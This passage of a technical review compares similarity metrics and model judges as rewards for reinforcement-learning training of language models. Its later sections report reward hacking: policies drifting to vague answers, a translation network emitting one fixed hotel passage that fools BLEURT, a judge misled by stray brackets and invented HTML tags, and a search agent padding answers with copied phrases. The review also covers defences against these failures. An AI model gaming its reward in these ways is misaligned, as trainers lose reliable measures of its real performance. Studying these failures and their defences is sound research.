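Han and colleagues described their judges in more detail. Their policy, Qwen2.5-Omni, receives a clip's video, sound and subtitles, reasons about them in writing, and names the emotions it detects. Before training, GPT-5 extracted short cues from each reference explanation, such as "furrowed brows" or "shaky voice". During training, an encoder compared each cue with every clause of the policy's reasoning. If M is a cue's highest cosine with any clause, the cue's score is

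s = max(M − 0.5, 0) / 0.5

When the highest cosine is 0.8, the score is 0.6, and when it is 0.45, the score is 0. The method averages the scores separately for visual cues, sound cues and statements that connect cues to emotions, then adds the three averages. This works like BERTScore's recall, but with clauses instead of tokens. It has no counterpart to precision, so an extra clause can raise this part of the reward but never lower it.

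The alternative was a 14-billion-parameter judge. One version scored the whole reasoning from 1 to 10, and the other checked each cue separately. The table gives average results on nine test sets: four for positive or negative sentiment, four for basic emotions and one for finer distinctions. The group averages in the first row are calculated from the published scores for each set.

| Reward for the reasoning | Sentiment | Basic emotions | Finer emotions | Average | Seconds per sample |
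|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.10 | 72.40 | 66.86 | 77.87 | |
| Judge, whole reasoning | 86.17 | 71.95 | 67.58 | 77.75 | 0.15 |
| Judge, each cue | 84.97 | 74.63 | 66.14 | 78.28 | 0.35 |
| Similarity to cues | 85.83 | 76.18 | 67.09 | 79.45 | 0.07 |

The similarity reward had the highest average score and took a fifth as long as the cue-by-cue judge, not counting the preparation done with GPT-5. It outscored that judge in all three groups of tests, by the most on basic emotions. About half of its improvement over the first row comes from one test set, MER23, where the score rose from 78.16 to 85.40.

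The tests have fixed emotion labels, so the comparison between policies does not depend on the judge or the similarity reward's encoder. The cue-by-cue judge used the same cues as the similarity reward, so the two rewards differed mainly in how they compared those cues with the policy's reasoning.

The researchers chose the weight of the similarity reward by its results on these tests, and they don't report doing the same for the judges. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because every weight they tried from 0.2 to 0.5 averaged at least 79.03. Weights of 0.6 or more eventually made the policy lose its output format. A more serious concern is that the judge variants may have lacked the reward for naming the right emotions, since the researchers describe them as using "only these judge rewards". That would have put them at a disadvantage unrelated to judging.

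The full method is harder to compare with a judge because it combines the similarity reward with an extra loss. The method hides part of the video or sound, and the loss pushes the policy to change its word probabilities in the clauses that describe what is hidden. For example, a claim that a man is frowning should depend on the picture and not on his angry voice. The method finds these clauses using the same cosines as the reward, and a judge's single mark can't identify them. With the loss, the average rises to 81.05. The judge comparison appears to leave the loss out, since its figure of 79.45 is also the result for the similarity reward alone, so only the gain up to 79.45 should count in favour of similarity.

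### Where BERTScore fell behind

A language model represents the text it reads as vectors. Zhao and colleagues took the vector at the last token and trained a model, called an inverter, to write out the original text from it. A similarity score seems ideal for this task because the goal is to reproduce a known text. In the experiment that included BERTScore, the inverter was based on Qwen3-4B and decoded vectors from that same model.

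They trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers instead of groups. For each vector, the inverter wrote eight reconstructions, and the reward picked the best and the worst as a pair. DPO then minimises

−log σ(β × (log(p⁺ / p⁺_start) − log(p⁻ / p⁻_start)))

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, the other two are the starting model's probabilities, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.474 when the difference between the two logarithms reaches 5. The reward is used only to choose which answers form the pair. It doesn't appear in the formula, so the gap between the two answers' scores doesn't affect the DPO loss.

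For the judge-based rewards, Qwen3-32B answered a question about the original text after reading only the reconstruction, then saw the original and marked its own answer from 0 to 4. "Gist" questions were about the overall meaning, and "detail" questions were about a particular fact. The table gives results on 1,560 texts. The last column shows the overlap between the proper nouns and numbers in the reconstruction and those in the original.

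| Training reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | Not reported |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |

Training on BERTScore lowered gist by 0.007 and detail by 0.003. These drops are too small to mean much, since the improvements in gist and detail had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.009 across five training runs with the main reward. BERTScore didn't rise either, so the experiment doesn't show how a reconstruction changes when its BERTScore goes up. Choosing pairs by BERTScore taught this inverter almost nothing, possibly because its earlier training on predicting the exact words of the originals had left little for BERTScore to add.

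The researchers also selected pairs differently depending on the reward. For gist and detail, the two scores in a pair had to differ by more than 0.2, while for BERTScore any positive difference was enough. They then kept the 18,295 BERTScore pairs with the largest differences, to match the number for gist. The amount of training data was therefore similar, but the pairs could come from different texts.

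The success of the judge-based rewards is weaker evidence, because the same model, questions and marking instructions produced both the rewards and the final scores. Training on gist lowered the measures that didn't come from this judge, with BERTScore falling from 0.424 to 0.348 and the overlap of names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201.

Another test used a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and an inverter based on Llama-3.1-8B. After four rounds of training on a mixture of gist, detail, and names and numbers, the inverter's score for conveying the intent of harmful requests rose from 0.64 to 0.77. On summaries of patients' notes, its accuracy in giving the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as a model that hadn't seen any text. The judge-based training seems to have made the inverter better at conveying the general meaning but worse at preserving some facts.

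*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* found a clearer disadvantage for BERTScore. PrefBERT is an encoder with 150 million parameters that processes a reference answer and a candidate answer together. The researchers trained it on 19,000 examples of candidate answers rated for quality from 1 to 5, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Like BERTScore, PrefBERT needs a reference and no judge prompt, but it was trained on ratings to recognize which differences matter.

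The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 29,500 questions, sampling four answers per question. The questions came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, a set of model-written instructions and answers, and a set built from web documents. GPT-4 marked the results from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors marked the larger policies' answers to 150 questions.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | 3B, words per answer |
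|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Imitating the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated both policies trained with BERTScore worse than before training, and the smaller one much worse. Human raters found the larger one about as good as before training. Neither evaluation showed a worthwhile gain from BERTScore, and both ranked PrefBERT above it.

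The size of PrefBERT's lead among human raters is uncertain. Its overall mark of 3.36 is lower than its marks on all three collections (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so it can't be their average. The raters didn't see the models' names, but authors who knew the project could have guessed them from the formatting, because 81% of the PrefBERT policy's answers used Markdown, compared with 24% of the BERTScore policy's.

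The paper suggests that BERTScore and ROUGE-L gave too weak a training signal, because their averages changed little during training. That explanation doesn't fit GRPO, which scales small differences up to full-size advantages. BERTScore also rose by 0.25, which is a lot for this metric. In the Greek exam study, the average scores of a weak and a strong model differed by only a few hundredths. The policy apparently learned to raise BERTScore, and its answers became more generic. This is stronger evidence against BERTScore than the result from Zhao and colleagues, where the score never changed.

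### BLEU and the quality of references

Chang and colleagues had better results with BLEU, a cruder metric, but the results depended on the choice of reference. They tested it on pairs of answers for which real users had chosen a winner. With a single reference written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU's ranking matched the users' choice more than 72% of the time. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the figure fell to 60.9%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer.

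A strong model can also write poor references for this purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and agreement was 69.5%. Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference models, agreement tended to fall as the difference in length grew (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched words in a long reference obscure the differences between two short answers. BLEU did best on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct solutions can look quite different.

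The paper gives two figures for the 27-billion-parameter reward model, 75.6% and 77.6%. With five references, BLEU scored 1.4 points below the lower figure and 3.4 points below the higher one. Each percentage is based on 889 questions and has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the smaller gap could easily be due to chance, while the larger one is more likely to be real. The paper's claim that BLEU almost matches the large reward model is therefore better supported if the lower figure is right. But the higher figure fits better with the detailed results, which give 76.7% for a smaller reward model.

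Even the correct figure would be for an easier task than GRPO's, because the pairs came from two different models. GRPO has to rank several answers from one policy, which are usually more alike. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score, after both were put on a common scale, agreed with users more often than either score alone, so the two scores make partly different mistakes.

Chang and colleagues trained each base model on the 5,000 instructions, from a pool of 50,000, on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. They used the references that came with the instructions; people wrote 45.2% of the references in the pool. They compared BLEU as a reward with the smaller of the two reward models, which has 8 billion parameters. Choosing instructions by BLEU might favour the policy trained with BLEU, but the policy trained with the reward model did about as well when the researchers chose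 instructions by the reward model's own scores. The table shows averages over four instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | Not tested |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

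The random rewards are a useful control, because earlier work found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards. In this experiment, random rewards helped little or did harm, so BLEU's gains came from the information in the score.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the reward-model policy's average lead of 1.3 points comes entirely from MT-Bench, an 80-question benchmark where it scored 76.8 and the BLEU policy scored 70.8. The two policies were within 0.6 points on each of the other three benchmarks. The reward-model policy won on all four benchmarks with Qwen2.5-3B. With Llama, the BLEU policy was slightly ahead on average, though imitation beat both. Model judges score these benchmarks, but Chang and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers, and these raters found the BLEU and reward-model policies about equally good.

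These experiments used BLEU as the reward. BERTScore might train an equally good policy, since it agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. The results on open-ended questions are a reason for caution about this, although those questions also had different references.

### Why the results differ

Three of the studies trained a model to imitate the references, which gives a rough check on the references' quality. If the model gets worse, its own answers were probably better than the references, and rewarding similarity to them is likely to make its answers worse.

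| Task and measure | Before | After imitating the references | After a similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, 3B, GPT-4's marks | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.49 (BERTScore) |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, benchmark average | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 (BLEU) |
| Exam explanations, Elo | 1503.8 | 1484.7 | 1554.4 (cosine) |

The first two rows fit this explanation. The Reddit answers used as references were often casual and sometimes wrong, and imitating them lowered the model's score by a full mark out of five. BERTScore then rewarded the policy for resembling those same answers. PrefBERT used them too, but it was trained on ratings and may have learned to give a high score to an answer that is better than its reference.

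The exam explanations fit this pattern less well, because imitating the tutors lowered the Elo rating slightly, while rewarding similarity to their explanations raised it by 70 points. The similarity training started from the model trained to imitate the tutors and also rewarded correct answers, which may account for some of the gain. Imitation is also an imperfect check, since the training settings can also cause a poor result.

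How well a similarity reward works also depends on the task. The similarity reward for emotions measured only whether the policy had mentioned certain cues, which a trainer can list in advance. A reference answer to an open-ended question is one of many good answers, so a low similarity may only mean that the policy gave a different good one. But the inverter experiment shows that BERTScore may not be useful even when only one text is correct.

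Much of the disagreement between the studies may come from their evaluators. GPT-4 gave the reward model's policy the highest mark among the small models on open-ended questions, but human raters ranked it below the untrained model because its answers were far too long. Only language models evaluated the Italian exam explanations. Their preferences would probably help the policy trained with a model judge, so this bias is unlikely to explain that policy's low rating.

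### What a two-by-two experiment would need

To separate the effects of scale and source, a researcher would train four policies: one on a graded similarity score, one on the same score cut to 0/1, one on a judge's graded marks, and one on those marks cut to 0/1. Suppose their final results on some measure of quality were as follows.

| | 0/1 | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 50 | 54 |
| Judge | 57 | 58 |

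Grading the reward adds 4 points when it comes from similarity and 1 point when it comes from the judge. Using similarity instead of the judge lowers the result by 7 points when both rewards are 0/1. Graded similarity therefore ends up 3 points behind the 0/1 judge, and comparing only those two could wrongly suggest that grading doesn't help.

The 0/1 rewards should come from applying a cutoff to the graded scores, because asking the judge a separate pass-or-fail question would change its prompt as well as its scale. Each reward source's cutoff should pass the same share of the starting policy's answers. If one source passed half of them and the other only 5%, all the answers in a group would get identical rewards far more often with the second source, and the policy trained on it would have less to learn from. Pass rates will drift apart during training, and the researcher should record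 them.

The judge should see the same reference as the metric, since otherwise a difference between the policies might reflect unequal information. Any additional reward, such as a point for a correct answer, should be the same in all four runs or absent. Keeping it makes the runs more realistic but can hide differences, as it probably did for accuracy in the Italian study. The effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation should be compared separately, because the division removes the lower variance of graded rewards and amplifies small errors in them.

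The researcher needs to repeat each of the four runs with different random seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the 1.2-point lead over the cue-by-cue judge in the emotion study would be inconclusive. Ten runs of each would reduce the standard error to 0.45 points. The researcher should also use several judge prompts and several sets of references, or the result may apply only to one prompt or one style of reference.

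Finally, the evaluation has to be independent of all four rewards. Fixed labels are best where the task has them. For open-ended answers, people who didn't work on the project should compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which. A win rate from 150 comparisons has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluation needs about 780 comparisons.

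## How training exploits similarity scores and judges

Tests of a score use answers that models already tend to write. Training changes what the policy writes and favours any answer that scores well, including answers that score higher than they should. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on training translation models, calls this reward exploitation by its more common name, "reward hacking".

Even a very rare scoring error can matter. Suppose 99.9% of a policy's answers are good and score about 0.70, while 0.1% are worthless and score 0.90. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain one answer of each kind, so a test on pairs would show almost no errors. If training uses this score as the reward, with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

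| β | Worthless answers under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 13% |
| 0.02 | 96% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

A real run may stop before it reaches this point, or never sample a worthless answer. GRPO also rescales the rewards, which changes the figures. But training is more likely to find such an error the longer it runs and the more answers it samples.

### Answers that resemble every reference

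A policy that can't tell which answer is right can raise its average similarity score by being vague. Suppose two reference answers are equally likely to be right, and the cosine between their whole-text vectors is 0.6. If the policy copies one at random, it scores 1 or 0.6, for an average of 0.8. A vague answer whose vector lies halfway between theirs has a cosine of √((1 + 0.6) / 2), or 0.894, with both. Under a 0/1 reward for correct answers, the guess would score 0.5 on average and the vague answer would score 0.

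When there are many possible references, the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to them points towards the average of their vectors. This may be why the policy's answers became more generic when it was trained on open-ended questions with BERTScore as the reward. Pappone and colleagues counteract this by subtracting each answer's similarity to an average text from its score.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained small translation networks on reference translations, then fine-tuned each on one automatic metric. The fine-tuning shifted probability towards the higher-scoring of 12 candidate translations for each source sentence. The metrics included BLEURT, a network trained to predict human ratings; COMET, a similar network that also reads the source sentence; and BARTScore, which uses the probability that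 a language model gives to the text. The table shows the percentage change in four of the scores for English-to-German translation. A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.

| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

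The network trained on BLEURT translated more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences into one of two nearly identical German passages praising a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT gave this "universal translation" 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". When translating from German to English, a network trained on BARTScore produced strings of "Mallorca!".

Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel passages to the many hotel reviews in the training data, which made such sentences easy for the network to produce. BLEURT's own training data came from similar collections. BARTScore has a different weakness. Because it is based on probability, it favours text that is easy to generate. Training with a variant of BARTScore led to universal endings, which the network could add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

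BERTScore didn't produce a universal translation. It matches token by token, which makes it harder for one fixed sentence to match every reference. However, the network trained on BERTScore reached its best score after 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT, and improved very little. The experiment therefore didn't show what happens when training raises BERTScore a lot.

These networks were small and the training method is now old, but newer metrics have similar flaws. *Mending the Holes* (2026) shows cases where MetricX, another learned translation metric, gives misleading scores, and reports that such flaws lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

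### Right words, wrong content

A similarity score can also miss the one detail that matters, as BERTScore did in the Greek exam question about candies. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) studied this problem in language models that simulate an environment, such as an online shop, for a software agent. After each click, the model predicts the text of the next page. A prediction is useful if the agent does what it would have done on the real page.

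The researchers edited pages by removing either products the agent didn't need or the product it was about to choose. The table shows how several measures scored the edited pages, with higher scores meaning a better match with the original.

| Measure | Irrelevant products removed | Needed product removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4o judge, page content only | 0.466 | 0.824 |
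| Behaviour-based reward | 0.763 | 0.100 |

The first three measures give a higher score to the page on which the agent can't finish its task than to the page that still contains everything the agent needs. If these two pages formed a GRPO group, the useless page would get an advantage of +1 and the useful one −1. The judge did no better than the similarity scores because it compared only the content of the pages. It might have done better if its prompt had named the product the agent wanted.

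Removing the needed product left most of the page's words unchanged, so the two edits probably differed in size as well as importance. A test with edits of equal size would show whether these measures favour important changes or are only insensitive to them.

The behaviour-based reward uses a second, fixed language model. This model gives the action recorded on the real page an average log-probability per token of a when its input contains the real page, and b when its input contains the predicted page instead. The reward is exp(−|a − b|). If a is −0.2 and b is −2.5, the reward is exp(−2.3), or about 0.10.

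Huang and colleagues then used GRPO to train simulators on this reward and on word-overlap F1. They let agents choose actions in each simulator, replayed those actions in the real shop, and counted successes among the tasks each agent could already solve there. An agent based on Qwen3-8B could already solve 29 of the 200 tasks. Of these, 10 (34.5%) succeeded when it used the simulator from before GRPO, 9 (31.0%) with the simulator trained on F1, and 14 (48.3%) with the one trained on the behaviour-based reward. With so few tasks and one training run per reward, the decline under F1 means little. The page edits are stronger evidence against word overlap than these training results.

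### A search agent with a rising reward

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The agent's first graded reward was the F1 score for word overlap between its answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris, France", the answer "Lyon, France" earns 0.5 despite naming the wrong city.

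According to Verma, the agent raised its F1 by guessing better from memory instead of learning to search, but the book gives no figures for this. In a later run with F1 as the only reward, the agent made many unnecessary searches and training collapsed, so Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

The book gives figures for a reward that added four parts to F1. One rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved documents, and the others penalised excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302 and, with the maximum answer length doubled, again at step 1,416.

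The part of the reward for retrieved words also measures word overlap, and it gave credit even when the answer was wrong. An agent could get this credit by copying a phrase from any document it found. At step 1,000, about 88% of answers counted as supported by the documents, which fits this explanation. The experiment doesn't show that F1 alone would have caused the same decline.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Verma reports that two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. The book does not explain this difference, which is larger than the fall in accuracy during the exploited run.

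### When the reward comes from a judge

Judges can be too lenient towards wrong answers that are long or sound confident, and a policy can learn to write such answers. It can also find weaknesses in the judge that nobody expected. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. A rule-based check measured accuracy but was not used in this training.

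The judge's marks for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters rose sharply, while the policy's accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9%. The researchers saw answers filled with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which apparently caused the judge to mark them wrongly. Giving a judge the correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that it will compare the policy's answer with it properly.

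Part of the fall may come from the check, because rule-based checks usually look for the answer in a particular format and can miss a correct one among stray brackets. The exploit was still harmful, since the judge's marks no longer helped the policy produce usable answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't have caused the problem, because the training method left it out.

### Which reward errors do harm

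These cases involve errors that training sought out, but many errors have little effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by what they do to a policy. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed set of answers to one question, with exact updates instead of samples. Each answer has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability. If the answers share no features, the logit of an answer changes at the rate

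probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

The probability of a likely answer of moderate quality can therefore grow faster than that of a rare excellent one. The next table uses rewards from the paper's simulations and made-up starting probabilities. Many bad answers, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 79% of the starting probability.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Rate of change | Rate if the mediocre answer gets −1 |
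|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | +0.284 | −0.004 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit grows about 18 times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer's probability falls at first because the mediocre answer takes up more of the total probability. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best answer is very rare, so both logits barely change and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Mistakenly giving the mediocre answer −1 speeds up training.

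The most harmful error is to give a bad answer a higher reward than the best one, since the policy can then end up producing the bad answer. A smaller error, giving a bad answer a middling reward, can stall training at that answer if it starts out more likely than the best one. Under BERTScore, a wrong answer that reuses the reference's wording often meets both conditions.

Other errors are usually harmless. An answer whose reward is below the policy's starting average generally won't gain probability, so it hardly matters whether nonsense gets a BERTScore of 0.5 or 0. Errors on very unlikely answers also have little effect, but only for a limited time. The proof guarantees this only for answers below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so it doesn't rule out rare worthless answers taking over, as in the first example.

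The same theory helps explain why tests on fixed pairs of answers predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the reward models' ranking accuracy with how much the policies improved. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores wrong rankings when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement with a separate reward model, which may also make errors.

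### Partial credit

A 0/1 reward for full success gives mediocre answers no points, and the theory suggests this can be an advantage. Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 point only for following both.

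When the policy started out following one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the 0/1 reward could teach both. When the two started at similar rates, both rewards tended to work well. However, the paper also reports a case with very different starting rates in which partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the 0/1 reward failed.

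To see why either outcome is possible, suppose the policy follows the easy instruction 80% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time, independently. It then follows both 4% of the time. In groups of eight, the rewards have the following effects.

| Groups of eight | 0/1 reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards tie | 72% | 12% |
| Rewards differ, but no answer follows both | 0% | 60% |
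| At least one answer follows both | 28% | 28% |

Partial credit gives the policy a training signal in most of the groups that tie under the 0/1 reward. But in those groups, 99% of the answers that earn half a point follow only the easy instruction, so the updates mostly reinforce following that one. This helps if following the easy instruction makes the hard one easier to learn, and hurts if it gets in the way. Similarly, in the theory, a mediocre answer needn't block progress if it shares features with the best answer, but it delays training further if their features conflict.

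Breaking many ties is therefore not enough to justify graded rewards. If the policy already sometimes succeeds fully, a 0/1 reward may be better despite the ties.

### Defences and their evidence

One defence is a correctness gate. Verma multiplied the other four parts of the reward by a smooth factor that is close to zero for wrong answers. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped, and that a comparison run without the gate did not collapse but got worse. The gate is only as reliable as the measure of correctness that controls it. With word-overlap F1, the factor is still 0.31 for the wrong answer "Lyon, France", compared with 0.73 for the correct city.

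Combining metrics with different weaknesses can prevent universal translations. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT and BERTScore together, the hotel passages disappeared. They measured the variety of the 3,003 translations by entropy, which reaches 11.55 when all of them are different. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58, the entropy of about 96 equally common sentences, and training on both metrics gave 11.55. Putting 40% to 60% of the training weight on imitating the reference translations also kept the other metrics from collapsing.

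Using several references for each question reduces the penalty for correct answers with different wording, but it can also give wrong answers more texts to resemble. Of two earlier candidates, the correct "The patient takes five tablets each day" scored 0.80 on ROUGE-L against its closest reference, and the incorrect "The right daily dose is nine pills" scored 0.86. Taking the highest score therefore favours the wrong dose, while averaging over both references favours the right one, by 0.55 to 0.50. Extra references also wouldn't stop a universal translation, which scores well against all of them. Chang and colleagues' comparison of BLEU with users' choices doesn't show whether extra references prevent exploitation in training.

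A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards an exploit. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective. The idea is that an exploit often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the answer changes the reward a lot. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | 0.5B, rule-based reward | 1.5B, rule-based reward | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
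|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing but helped the smaller one only slightly. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by about 8 points. Gradient regularisation did better in every column, although the paper reports repeated runs only for the smaller policy.

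It might help less with similarity scores. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong. BERTScore changes little when one word changes, so a wrong answer worded like the reference may lie in such a region.

None of these defences makes the reward a safe measure of progress, so the trainer also needs an independent evaluator. In the GSM8K runs, the judge's rising marks looked like success until the rule-based check showed that they were not. The evaluator should be as different from the reward as possible. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tend to rise and fall together, so they may fail to detect the same errors.

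The checks also need enough questions. The standard error of a measured fall in accuracy like the search agent's, from 26.8% to 19.9%, is about 10 points on a test with 36 questions and 2.7 points on one with 500. Small tests also exaggerate the quality of whichever version scores best. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a test of about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% when the test had 500.
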